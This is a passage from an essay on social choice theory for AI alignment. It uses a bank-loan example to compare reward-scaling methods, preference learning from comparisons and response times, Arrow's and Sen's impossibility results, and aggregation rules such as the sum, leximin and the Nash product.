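where $\mu_i$ is the party's average reward over the options and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards typically lie from that average. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend this method in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they offer the method for comparing people as well. Their test is whether a scaling gives every party an equal say.

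Range scaling can fail that test badly. Among ten options, a party that only cares whether an option breaks a certain rule might score five of them 0 and five 1. Another party might score one option 0, one 1 and the other eight 0.5. Range scaling leaves both sets of scores unchanged because they already run from 0 to 1. The first party's scores then differ by a full point in 25 of the 45 possible pairs of options, and the second party's in only one. The standard deviations are 0.50 and about 0.22, so variance scaling more than doubles the second party's differences relative to the first's.

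In the philosophers' own, more extreme example, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism with upper and lower limits on value, and 1% in a theory that forbids all lying. Range scaling treats one lie as being as bad under the second theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is under the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer to save her family. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues formalize the idea of an equal say in two ways. Variance scaling follows from reasonable assumptions under both, but range scaling does under only one, so they tentatively prefer variance scaling.

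These methods disagree about the loan, even though all of them start from the same table and add at the end:

| Scaling before adding | Full loan | Smaller loan | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.90 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Range | 1.67 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| Variance | 0.29 | 1.04 | −1.32 |
| Each party's rewards divided by their sum | 1.15 | 1.09 | 0.77 |

Range scaling moves the recommendation to the smaller loan mainly because of the regulator. The regulator's rewards span only 0.30, so scaling more than triples them and raises its preference for the smaller loan from 0.10 to 0.33. The applicant's rewards already span 0.95 and barely change. If the regulator really cares less about this loan than the applicant does, scaling has removed a real difference between them.

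Whether that is a mistake depends on why the designer scales the preferences. The designer might believe that everyone's strongest preferences are equally strong, which is a bold claim about the world. Or the designer might accept that some parties care far more than others, and scale anyway so that those parties don't win every decision. Robbins would have had less to object to in the second case, since the designer is openly making a choice about fairness.

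### An unwanted option that changes the loan

Range and variance both depend on which options are included. Suppose the bank adds an oversized loan to the options, with rewards of 0 for the bank, 0.90 for the applicant and 0 for the regulator. All three parties prefer the full loan to this one. After range scaling, the totals are 2.23 for the full loan, 2.20 for the smaller loan, 1.57 for refusal and 0.89 for the oversized loan, so the recommendation switches back to the full loan.

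The oversized loan does this by becoming the worst option for both the bank and the regulator. The bank's range grows from 0.50 to 0.80 and the regulator's from 0.30 to 0.70, which shrinks the scaled differences between their other options. Their combined preference for the smaller loan over the full one falls from 0.73 to 0.39, while the applicant's opposite preference stays at 0.42, so the full loan wins. Variance scaling has the same problem here and picks the full loan by 1.29 to 1.27. Anyone who chooses which options to include can therefore influence the result without changing any scores.

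Gonczarowski and Segev (2024) recall in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called range scaling "extremely unsatisfactory" because of this defect. Their remedy is to take each party's minimum and maximum over only the Pareto frontier, which contains the options, and lotteries over options, that nobody can improve on for one party without making another worse off. The oversized loan isn't on the frontier, so adding it changes nothing and the smaller loan keeps its lead of 1.98 to 1.67. But an option on the frontier can still stretch a party's range and change the result.

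Peitler and Schlag describe the choice more generally. They split Arrow's demand into two conditions. One forbids the ranking of the menu to depend on preferences about options outside it, and the other forbids it to change when someone removes an option from the menu. Given their other axioms, keeping the first and weakening the second leads to range scaling over the current menu. Doing the reverse leads to range scaling over every option that could conceivably arise. (Both theorems need at least $2n + 4$ conceivable options for $n$ parties, so ten for the loan.)

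Scaling over all conceivable options would keep changes to the menu from affecting the bank's recommendation, because the oversized loan would be on the longer list whether or not the bank offered it. But someone has to decide what goes on that list, and if it includes the collapse of the bank, the bank's stake in one ordinary loan becomes tiny. That may be correct, because the bank makes thousands of loans and the applicant may need only this one. Scaling over the menu gives both of them a full point at stake every time. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer scaling across all the decisions a party might face, although they concede that it is much harder in practice.

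They also prove that scaling by the menu can produce a cycle, with $A$ chosen over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$ on three separate menus. With range scaling, this can happen because every party that isn't indifferent between the two options on a menu gives one of them 0 and the other 1. Adding the scores is then equivalent to a majority vote, which can produce cycles.

Vineis and colleagues, whose framework the loan example uses, say in a footnote to the July 2025 version of their paper that they normalize rewards to between 0 and 1 "without loss of generality, ensuring comparability". In mathematics, "without loss of generality" means that every other case reduces to the one assumed. That is true for one party considered alone, but not when parties' rewards are added, on either reading of "normalize". If it means stretching each party's rewards to fill the whole range, the recommendation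 changes from the full loan to the smaller one. If it only means keeping rewards somewhere between 0 and 1, it stops a party from entering a reward of a million but doesn't fix the units. Halving the applicant's rewards to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.025 keeps them within bounds and describes the same applicant, but the totals become 1.40 for the full loan and 1.50 for the smaller one.

### What pairwise comparisons leave out

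Annotators who compare a language model's answers reveal much less about their preferences than they would by choosing among a set of gambles. They are often anonymous, and the developer may never hear from the same person again.

Suppose a bank asks 100 customers to choose between two repayment plans, and 60 choose plan A. If every customer would gain 0.1 from getting the plan they prefer, plan A's total gain is larger by $60 \times 0.1 - 40 \times 0.1 = 2$. If the 40 who chose plan B would each gain 0.9 from it instead, plan A's total is smaller by 30. The bank sees the same 60–40 split in both cases, so it can't tell from the choices alone which plan has the larger total gain.

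People's inconsistency generally doesn't help to measure total welfare, even though someone with a weak preference will sometimes pick the other plan. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that unless the probability of choosing an option rises linearly with the strength of the preference, two populations can give identical shares of answers and still differ in total welfare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that learning the average reward from anonymous comparisons is impossible. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that an even split may come either from lasting differences between people or from people with no real preference whom the question forced to choose.

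*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a single comparison per person is enough to find the option with the highest total welfare. The paper describes each option by a list of numerical features and each person by a list of weights on those features, and it lets the researcher ask about any combination of features. It also assumes that every person's list of weights has the same geometric length, which rules out a customer who cares more about everything than another customer does. This last assumption is another way of scaling, and without it the 40 customers with a strong preference would cause the same trouble as before.

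Even on these assumptions, a single comparison per person can't reveal how unequal the result would be. A population divided into two exactly opposed camps splits 50–50 on every question, and so does one whose tastes point evenly in every direction. Asking each person two questions distinguishes these populations, because in the divided one a person's first answer predicts the second. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify the whole distribution of tastes, as does one graded question that asks whether the person strongly prefers an option. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for asking people to pick the best of three. A designer who knows the distribution could maximize total reward, penalize inequality or apply some other standard.

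Response times could indicate how strongly people prefer an option without extra questions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites a large psychological literature linking how fast people choose to how strongly they prefer their choice. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes experiments in which response times often correlate with the preference strengths that models infer from choices.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, turn this into a method for estimating a population's average preference. They use the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a boundary at $+b$ or $-b$, and then picks the corresponding option. The evidence drifts at a rate $v$, the difference in utility between the options. The probability of choosing the option at $+b$ is

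$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2bv}}.$$

Choices depend only on the product $bv$ of the boundary $b$ and the preference strength $v$, so a strong preference with a low boundary can produce the same choices as a weak preference with a high boundary, but with different response times. The method first estimates $b$ from the response times, relying mostly on the quickest answers. It then averages everyone's choices, giving fast answers more weight than slow ones. With enough data, the result approaches the true average of $v$, even if each person answers only once.

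In simulations, the error of a standard method that uses only choices eventually stopped shrinking as data was added, while the new method's error kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and a larger one later. They measured how closely the direction of each estimate matched that of the average of the participants' individual preferences, with 1 as a perfect match. The new method scored about 0.998 and the standard one about 0.994, so the standard method left little room for improvement on this dataset.

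The method depends on everyone sharing the same boundary. A careful person with a high boundary takes longer to answer, and the model would infer a weak preference from the delay. The real-data test can't rule this out, because the researchers built its target by averaging estimates from each participant's choices, and those estimates are comparable only if the participants are equally cautious. The researchers acknowledge that caution may vary between annotators and discuss adjustments. A common boundary may be a tolerable approximation for people clicking through similar questions, but it clearly isn't for the parties to a loan, because a credit committee that takes two weeks to decide would appear to care far less than an applicant who answers in two seconds.

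## Knowing what no rule can deliver from rankings alone

Every method for putting rewards on one scale compares the parties somehow, by judgement or by formula. A designer who shares Robbins's doubts about such comparisons could use only each party's ranking of the actions. This works well on the loan table. The bank and the regulator prefer the smaller loan to the full one, and the applicant and the regulator prefer the smaller loan to refusal, so it beats each alternative by two to one. The full loan also beats refusal by two to one. These majorities give a complete collective ranking without anyone having to judge whether 0.10 matters as much to the regulator as to the applicant.

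Now suppose the applicant wants to open a restaurant, and the smaller loan would pay for only half of it. The applicant would rather be refused than take the smaller loan and end up in debt without a restaurant.

| Party | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Refusal | Smaller loan | Full loan |
| Applicant | Full loan | Refusal | Smaller loan |
| Regulator | Smaller loan | Full loan | Refusal |

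Refusal now beats the smaller loan, the smaller loan beats the full loan, and the full loan beats refusal, each by two to one. Condorcet described this pattern, a majority cycle, in 1785. Whichever option the system recommends, two of the three parties would prefer the same alternative.

Voting in rounds doesn't help. If the loan officer first compares refusal with the smaller loan, refusal wins and then loses to the full loan. If the officer first compares the two loans, the smaller one wins and then loses to refusal. The action left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order picks the outcome.

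Of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, 12 (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cycles become more common as parties and options are added if all combinations are equally likely, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Banks and borrowers don't form their preferences at random, so 5.6% is not an estimate of how often their rankings will produce a cycle.

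### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is only one of many rules, and another might do better. Arrow drew up five conditions a good rule should meet.

In the table below, a profile $p$ is a list of every party's ranking, and $F(p)$ is the collective ranking that the rule derives from it. The expression $x \succ_i y$ means that party $i$ prefers $x$ to $y$, and $x \succ y$ means that the collective ranking puts $x$ above $y$. A subscript $xy$ on a profile or ranking restricts it to the options $x$ and $y$.

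| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule can handle any combination of rankings | $F(p)$ exists for every profile $p$ |
| Ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | $F(p)$ is complete and transitive |
| Weak Pareto | If every party prefers $x$ to $y$, $x$ ranks higher | If $x \succ_i y$ for all $i$, then $x \succ y$ |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of two options depends only on how the parties order those two | If $p_{xy} = q_{xy}$, then $F(p)_{xy} = F(q)_{xy}$ |
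| Non-dictatorship | No party's strict preferences prevail in every profile | There is no $d$ such that $x \succ_d y$ implies $x \succ y$ for all $x$, $y$ and $p$ |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options and a finite number of parties greater than one. Majority voting fails only the ordering condition.

Independence is the hardest condition to understand. When the applicant changed their mind about the smaller loan, every party still ranked the full loan and refusal in the same order. A rule that satisfies independence must therefore keep the collective order of those two options unchanged.

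### A proof that starts from the loan

The argument below follows *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) and leaves out ties, which don't change the conclusion. A group prevails on a pair of options if the collective ranking matches the group's preference whenever all its members prefer one option and everyone else prefers the other. Because of independence, nothing else about the profile can affect how that pair is ranked.

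A group that prevails on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose the bank can put the full loan above refusal when the other two stakeholders want the reverse. Suppose also that the bank ranks the smaller loan first, the full loan second and refusal last, while the other two rank refusal first, the smaller loan second and the full loan last. Everyone prefers the smaller loan to the full one, so it ranks higher by the Pareto condition. The full loan ranks above refusal because the bank prevails on that pair. By the ordering condition, the smaller loan then ranks above refusal, although only the bank wanted that. The bank therefore prevails on this pair too, and repeating the step with other rankings covers every pair in both directions.

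For three parties, a rule is therefore determined by whether the bank, the applicant and the regulator can each prevail alone against the other two. These three yes-or-no answers give only eight rules to check.

- If exactly one party prevails alone, it wins every disagreement and is a dictator. This accounts for three rules.
- If no party prevails alone, the rule is majority voting, and the restaurant case produces a cycle.
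- If all three prevail alone, the minority always wins, and the restaurant case produces the same cycle in reverse.
- If exactly two prevail alone, which accounts for the other three rules, the rule can contradict a unanimous preference. Take the bank and the applicant as the two. Suppose everyone prefers the smaller loan to the full one, only the bank prefers the full loan to refusal, and only the applicant prefers refusal to the smaller loan. The full loan then ranks above refusal, and refusal above the smaller loan, so the full loan must rank above the smaller one, which nobody wants.

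With more parties there are too many rules to list, but the same two contradictions show that one party must be a dictator. Suppose the smallest group that prevails has at least two members, and split it into $A$ and $B$. Neither part prevails by itself, so everyone outside $A$ prevails against $A$, and everyone outside $B$ prevails against $B$. Let $A$ rank the options $z, x, y$, let $B$ rank them $x, y, z$, and let everybody else rank them $y, z, x$. The original group puts $x$ above $y$, everyone outside $A$ puts $y$ above $z$, and everyone outside $B$ puts $z$ above $x$, which is a cycle. So the smallest group must be a single party. If a group without that party could also prevail, the two would contradict a unanimous preference, as the bank and the applicant did, so no such group exists and the party is a dictator.

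Other proofs use a pivotal party instead. In *Three brief proofs of Arrow’s Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) moves one option from the bottom to the top of each party's ranking in turn, and shows that the first party whose changed ranking alters that option's place in the collective ranking must be a dictator. In *Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite*, Nipkow (2026) formalized two of Geanakoplos's proofs for the proof checker Isabelle.

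### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must handle every profile. Every rule except a dictatorship has a problem with at least one profile, but that may not be the one the loan officer faces. In the original example, majority voting gives a valid ranking that is identical to the regulator's. The regulator still isn't a dictator, because the bank and the applicant could outvote it in another case.

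The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes change, we should expect a new collective ranking but have no reason to demand that it resemble the old one. Some economists concluded that a rule only needs to deal with the preferences people actually have. A bank can't limit its rule this way, because it applies one system to thousands of applicants and has to choose the rule before it knows what they want. Little's point still counts against independence, since that condition ties the collective ranking under one set of preferences to the ranking under another.

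Arrow proved that rankings alone don't contain enough information to build a social welfare function that meets his conditions. Some writing on AI draws much broader conclusions. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites him for the absence of a "coherent, universally agreed-upon social welfare function". But coherent functions are easy to write down, such as the sum of the parties' rewards, and the theorem doesn't address whether everybody could agree on one.

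### What numbers add, and what comparisons add

Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when parties report numerical rewards instead of rankings, as long as nobody can compare rewards between parties. Without such comparisons, the rule has to give the same answer when someone multiplies all of one party's rewards by ten or adds a constant to them.

The reason is that independence restricts the rule to the two options it is comparing, so it has only two numbers from each party. Rescaling can turn the bank's 0.30 and 0.50 into 3 and 800, or into any other two numbers in the same order. The rule can therefore use only the order, which the rankings already gave. Range scaling avoids Sen's result only by breaking independence, as the oversized loan showed.

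Comparisons between parties help, and different kinds of comparison permit different rules. Sen specifies which changes to the parties' utility numbers carry no information, then requires the collective ranking to stay the same under those changes.

| What the designer can compare between parties | Changes that must not affect the ranking | A rule this permits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multiplying and shifting each party's rewards separately | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
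| Who is better off | Applying one increasing function to everybody's rewards | Maximize the lowest reward |
| Gains and losses | Multiplying all rewards by one number, and shifting each party's separately | Maximize the sum |
| Who is below a zero line | Applying any increasing function to each party's rewards that keeps zero fixed | Minimize the number of parties below the line |
| All of the above | Multiplying all rewards by one number | Maximize the sum of, for example, cube roots |

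A designer who trusts only judgements about who is better off can replace every reward in the original loan table with its cube root, since this keeps all such judgements the same. The worst-off party still does best under the smaller loan. But the full loan, which had the higher total before (1.90 against 1.80), now has the lower one (2.513 against 2.525). This designer therefore cannot choose by adding rewards, because the winner depends on a choice of numbers that the designer considers arbitrary.

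The rule that counts parties below a line needs little information. If 0.50 is the lowest acceptable reward, the full loan leaves one party below the line, refusal leaves two and the smaller loan leaves none. The rule is crude because it treats a party just below the line the same as one with nothing. It also needs a fixed tie-breaking party to satisfy the Pareto condition.

### The liberal paradox

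Comparable rewards don't solve a second problem, which Sen also published in 1970. It involves two people, whom Sen called Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd most wants Prude to read the book, would next prefer to read it himself, and least wants it to go unread. Prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it.

Suppose Lewd and Prude each have the right to decide whether they themselves read a book. Lewd would rather read it than have it go unread, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads". Prude would rather have it go unread than read it himself, so "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads". But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so the Pareto condition ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", which completes a cycle. Sen proved that no rule that accepts all preferences and avoids cycles can both satisfy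 the Pareto condition and give even two people one such right each. Knowing how much Lewd and Prude care would not change this, because neither the rights nor the Pareto condition depends on strength of preference.

One reply is to exclude preferences about other people's private business, which Stanford's chapter calls "nosy". This is close to Dworkin's filter for external preferences and has a similar drawback. The chapter notes that nosy preferences are very common in content moderation. Not wanting strangers to see bomb-making instructions is one, and few designers would want to exclude it.

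Other critics argue that Sen described rights wrongly, because a right to decide what to read is a power to act and needn't settle how society ranks the results. This removes the contradiction from the ranking, but if both men use their rights, Lewd reads the book and Prude doesn't, and both would have preferred the reverse. Sen concluded that respect for rights may sometimes require giving up the Pareto condition. That seems right for this example, since the two men agree only in wanting to interfere with each other.

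### What each way out costs

The designer can escape Arrow's theorem by giving up one of its conditions or by using more information than rankings. One option is to restrict the preferences that the rule has to handle. In the original table, the actions can be ordered by the amount lent, from refusal to the smaller loan to the full loan, and each party likes an action less the further it is from its favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of parties have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting never produces a cycle. The winner is the favourite of the median party, which has as many favourites on one side as on the other. Here the median party is the regulator, so the smaller loan wins.

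The restaurant applicant breaks the single-peaked pattern by ranking the middle action last. Reordering the actions can't fix this, because each one is somebody's last choice and one of them has to go in the middle. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2025) makes the same point about Condorcet's cycle. There is nothing odd about the applicant's ranking, so a designer who assumes single-peaked preferences will sometimes recommend a halfway option to people who have no use for one.

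Two people choosing a restaurant by price have a smaller problem, because Black's result requires an odd number of people. The designer can add a "phantom" party with a fixed ranking, but then has to choose that ranking. Deliberative polls provide some evidence that discussion brings people's preferences closer to a single line, but there is rarely time for a day of discussion when deciding on a loan application. For language models, researchers have tried a different restriction, assuming that each person ranks answers by a weighted list of the answers' features. But *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) reports that desirable social choice conditions can still fail in that setting.

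The case for dropping independence is stronger than its reputation. Holliday and Pacuit (2020) argue in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* that the same votes on two options can justify a verdict in one profile but not in another. In the original loan example, two of the three parties prefer the full loan to refusal, and no cycle casts doubt on that result. In the restaurant case, the votes on this pair are the same, but the three actions are symmetrical, so a rule that treats all parties and all actions alike must declare all three tied. Independence would then force the rule to declare the full loan and refusal tied in the original example as well.

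Holliday and Pacuit propose a weaker condition, under which a change elsewhere in the profile can cancel one option's victory over another only if it makes the majorities less coherent. Their rule, Split Cycle, ignores the smallest majority in each cycle, or all those tied for smallest. In the original example it picks the smaller loan. In the restaurant case every majority is two to one, so it ignores them all and returns all three actions. This accurately reflects the rankings but leaves the loan officer without a recommendation.

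Fairness is another reason to look beyond the pair. In an example from the economist Marc Fleurbaey, Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. To find out whether either envies the other, we need to know how they feel about swapping baskets, even if nobody is proposing a swap. Independence excludes that information. But giving up independence can also let irrelevant options affect the result, as the oversized loan did, and give parties more ways to gain by misreporting their preferences. The Borda rule, which scores options by their places in the rankings, has both problems.

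Relaxing the ordering condition is much less attractive. Allan Gibbard studied rules that forbid cycles of strict preference but allow $x$ to tie with $y$, and $y$ with $z$, while $x$ ranks above $z$. He proved that if such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, some group always gets its way when its members agree, and each member can veto any strict preference that goes against its own. If the group includes all three parties, every pair of actions in the loan table ties. If it includes only the bank and the regulator, the rule can rank the smaller loan above the full one, but only by ignoring the applicant.

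A lottery could also settle the restaurant case by giving each action a one-third chance, which treats everybody equally before the draw. One lottery rule, maximal lotteries, has a counterpart in the training of language models. But two applicants with identical files could receive different answers, which a bank would find hard to explain. And whichever action is drawn, two parties would both prefer the same alternative.

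The remaining option is to compare well-being across the parties. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, consider richer information about well-being the most promising way to escape Arrow's result. Some recent work on AI takes this approach. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, assumes numerical utilities and maximizes their total, subject to limits on how much harm any individual or group can suffer. Somebody then has to defend the comparisons, which can affect the result, as in the loan example, where halving the applicant's rewards was enough to change it.

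A less demanding kind of comparison uses grades. Each party grades each action as good, acceptable or poor, and the action with the best median grade wins. If the restaurant applicant grades both the smaller loan and refusal as poor, and the other parties grade their first choice as good, their second as acceptable and their third as poor, the median is acceptable for both loans and poor for refusal. Median grading meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and late in life Arrow acknowledged that his theorem didn't cover this kind of voting. But each grade has to mean about the same thing to everyone. If a strict bank and a generous applicant use the words differently, the grades provide no more information than rankings would, and a closely related impossibility result applies.

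### Whether one recommendation needs a ranking

Arrow asked for a complete ranking, but the loan officer needs only one action. The economist James Buchanan objected early on that a group isn't a person and needn't have orderly preferences. Arrow replied that a transitive ranking keeps the final choice from depending on the order in which options are compared. That matters when options are compared in rounds, but not when a system scores all three actions at once.

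Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, accordingly model a deployed AI system as a social choice function, which takes in everyone's preferences and returns an outcome. For a menu that never changes, Arrow's theorem has little force against such a function. One simple rule picks the action that beats both others by majority if there is one, and otherwise picks the regulator's favourite. It always gives an answer, never recommends something that every party likes less than another action, and has no dictator. (It does favour the regulator, and it isn't safe from misreporting, because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies even to a single choice from a fixed menu.)

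The problem returns when the available options change. In the restaurant case, this rule falls back on the regulator and recommends the smaller loan. If the bank then stops offering full loans, only the smaller loan and refusal remain. The bank and the applicant both prefer refusal, so the recommendation switches to refusal, even though the only option removed was one the rule had already passed over.

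A different rule might avoid this switch, but not every switch of this kind. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) presents a version of Arrow's theorem for choices, which shows that no rule can satisfy the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship while choosing consistently across menus. Consistency here means that an option chosen from a long menu is chosen again from any shorter menu that still contains it. The paper adds that weakening this requirement does little to avoid the problem.

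So how much the theorem constrains a recommender depends on how the recommender is used. A bank that always offers the same three actions can ignore the requirement for consistency across menus. But most banks change their products and set different limits for different borrowers. An applicant could then reasonably complain that a refusal depended on a loan the bank had withdrawn and wouldn't have recommended anyway.

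## Choosing a rule when rewards can be compared

A designer who compares rewards between parties can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but must then choose among many rules, which lead to different loan recommendations.

In the formulas below, $r_i(a)$ is party $i$'s expected reward from action $a$, and every party has the same weight.

### Adding rewards or raising the lowest

The simplest rule picks the action with the largest total:

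$$\max_a \sum_i r_i(a)$$

A gain of 0.10 counts the same whoever receives it, so the rule accepts a loss to one party whenever the others gain more between them. It picks the full loan. (The next section examines Harsanyi's argument that any acceptable rule must be a weighted sum.)

Choosing the option with the highest total reward can leave one party with nothing. Rewards of 0, 1 and 1 add up to 2.0, which beats the 1.8 from giving all three parties 0.6. A party whose rewards are much larger than the others' can also decide every case alone.

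Maximin looks only at the worst-off party:

$$\max_a \min_i r_i(a)$$

The maximin rule picks the option that leaves the worst-off stakeholder as well off as possible. In the loan example, it picks the smaller loan. Maximin relies on comparing who is better off, whereas the sum relies on comparing gains and losses. People usually associate maximin with the philosopher John Rawls, although he applied it to goods such as income and opportunities, not to welfare.

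Maximin has the opposite weakness to the sum. It ranks 0.51 for all three parties above rewards of 0.50, 1.00 and 1.00, so a gain of 0.01 for one party outweighs losses of 0.49 for each of the others. It also can't choose between actions with the same lowest reward. Leximin, the version Rawls endorsed, breaks these ties by comparing the second-lowest rewards, then the third-lowest, and so on. If we add someone who scores every action at 0.04, maximin produces a three-way tie, but leximin compares the next-lowest rewards and still picks the smaller loan.

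Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that there is little room for a rule between these two if the designer can compare both levels and gains but considers the zero point arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they kept Arrow's conditions but strengthened the Pareto condition so that an improvement for one party counts if nobody loses. They also required the rule to treat all parties alike, to ignore parties that are indifferent between all the actions, and not to let the best-off party always get its way. Every rule that meets these conditions is either leximin or, apart from how it breaks ties, the sum. A designer who wants something in between has to give up a condition or say what a reward of zero means.

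### Priority for the worse off

One way to use a meaningful zero is to transform each reward before adding, so that improvements count for more when they go to someone badly off. Philosophers call this priority for the badly off prioritarianism. The square root works because it is concave, meaning that its graph flattens as rewards rise. Raising a reward from 0.10 to 0.20 raises its square root by 0.13, while raising one from 0.80 to 0.90 adds only 0.05.

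Under priority for the worse off, the same improvement in reward matters more, morally, when the party receiving it has less reward. This is easy to confuse with the fact that an extra thousand dollars matters less to a rich person, but a good reward function already reflects that.

Square roots are one member of a family of rules. For an exponent $p$, the rule picks the action with the highest value of

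$$W_p(a) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i r_i(a)^p \quad (p \neq 0), \qquad W_0(a) = \sum_i \ln r_i(a).$$

At $p = 1$ this is the sum, and exponents between 0 and 1 give priority to the worse off. As $p$ approaches 0, $(r^p - 1)/p$ approaches the logarithm of $r$, which explains the second formula. Adding logarithms ranks actions in the same order as multiplying rewards, so $p = 0$ is the Nash product. With large negative exponents, the lowest reward swamps the rest. At $p = -10$, the bank's 0.30 under the full loan becomes about 169,000, while the regulator's 0.60 becomes 165 and the applicant's 1.00 stays at 1. The rule then behaves almost like leximin. (Dividing by $p$ makes these totals negative, so the rule avoids them. Without the division, $p = -1$ would recommend refusal, which leaves the applicant with 0.05.)

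In the loan table, the family's recommendation changes at an exponent of about 0.47. With an exponent of 0.5, the full loan wins by 2.322 to 2.318, and with 0.45 the smaller loan wins by 2.378 to 2.376. A moral argument is unlikely to be precise enough to favour 0.45 over 0.5.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, discuss the same difficulty for incomes. Rankings of income distributions depend heavily on how much inequality aversion the designer builds into the utility functions, and they say that "thoroughly rational observers can be in total disagreement" about that. In their view, theory can often show which value judgements are compatible, but it can't supply a complete recipe.

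A rule that gives priority to the worse off also depends on where zero is set, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Adding the cube roots of the rewards favours the smaller loan. But if the designer first adds 0.50 to every reward, the full loan wins by 3.105 to 3.095, even though the differences between rewards haven't changed.

### Multiplying rewards

The Nash product is the most popular rule in the middle of the family:

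$$\max_a \prod_i r_i(a)$$

Multiplying the rewards gives 0.18 for the full loan, 0.21 for the smaller loan and 0.016 for refusal. With multiplication, proportional changes count instead of absolute ones. Moving from the full loan to the smaller one raises the bank's reward by two-thirds and lowers the applicant's by two-fifths, and these changes cancel exactly, since $5/3 \times 3/5 = 1$. The regulator's reward rises by a sixth, so the smaller loan has the highest product.

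Vineis and colleagues list this rule twice in their appendix, once as a product and once as a sum of logarithms called "proportional fairness", and note that the two are equivalent. A framework that includes both as candidates therefore tests the same rule twice. Their list leaves out the plain sum.

The product works poorly when rewards are near zero. If one party's reward rises from 0.001 to 0.002, that makes up for another's falling from 1.00 to 0.50, though the first party has hardly gained anything. A reward of exactly 0 makes the product 0, whatever the others get. As with the other rules that give priority to the worse off, adding the same number to every reward can also change the recommendation. Some researchers add 1 to every reward to keep products from becoming tiny. Doing so in the table switches the recommendation to the full loan, by 4.16 to 4.08.

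### Bargaining and the disagreement point

The product comes from the theory of bargaining, where the parties multiply their gains over what they would get without a deal. If $d_i$ is party $i$'s reward at this disagreement point, the Nash bargaining rule is

$$\max_a \prod_i \bigl(r_i(a) - d_i\bigr), \qquad \text{with } r_i(a) \geq d_i \text{ for every } i.$$

John Nash proved in 1950 that, for two parties who can also agree on lotteries, this is the only solution that meets four conditions. It must not depend on the unit or the zero of either party's rewards. It must leave no way to improve things for both, and it must treat the parties alike when their positions are symmetrical. The last condition is that removing options it would not have picked must not change the outcome. (Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, the same name they use for Arrow's condition, which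 is different.)

The proof of Nash's rule starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains, and rescales each party's rewards so that both gain 1 from it. No other agreement can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between the two agreements, with a small chance of the other one, would have a larger product. If the parties could have any pair of gains adding up to 2 or less, the situation would be symmetrical, so the solution would have to be a gain of 1 for each. Removing the pairs that aren't actually available doesn't change that solution, and undoing the rescaling gives Nash's rule. A recommender that chooses among three fixed actions without lotteries uses Nash's formula but can't rely on this proof.

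Nash's rule also gives less to people who are more reluctant to take risks. Suppose two people split \$900 and get nothing if they disagree. One person's reward rises in proportion to the money, while the other's rises with its square root, which makes that person reluctant to gamble. The product of their rewards is largest when the cautious person gets \$300 and the other gets \$600, so the rule picks that split. An applicant who is cautious because they are poor would get less as a result.

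For the loan, the recommendation depends on the disagreement point. If the bank and the applicant fail to agree, there is no loan, so the obvious choice of disagreement point is refusal, with rewards of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.40. Compared with refusal, the bank loses 0.50 under the full loan and 0.30 under the smaller one. Neither loan improves on refusal for everyone, so the rule recommends refusal.

If everyone's disagreement point is zero, the rule compares the plain products of the rewards and selects the smaller loan. Suppose instead that the applicant could borrow from a more expensive lender, which raises the applicant's reward for refusal to 0.40. If the designer uses 0.40 as the applicant's disagreement point and leaves the others at zero, the full loan wins by 0.108 to 0.070. The rule therefore recommends a larger loan for an applicant who could borrow elsewhere than for one who could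 not.

Choosing the disagreement point therefore means deciding what each party is entitled to before the bargaining starts. Setting it at refusal recognizes the bank's right to keep its money, while setting it at zero gives the bank no credit for that right. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, consider this a minor assumption because scoring a fallback is much like scoring any other action. The scoring is indeed similar, and the designer of the loan system already knows the scores for refusal, but those scores can't settle whether refusal is a fair place to start.

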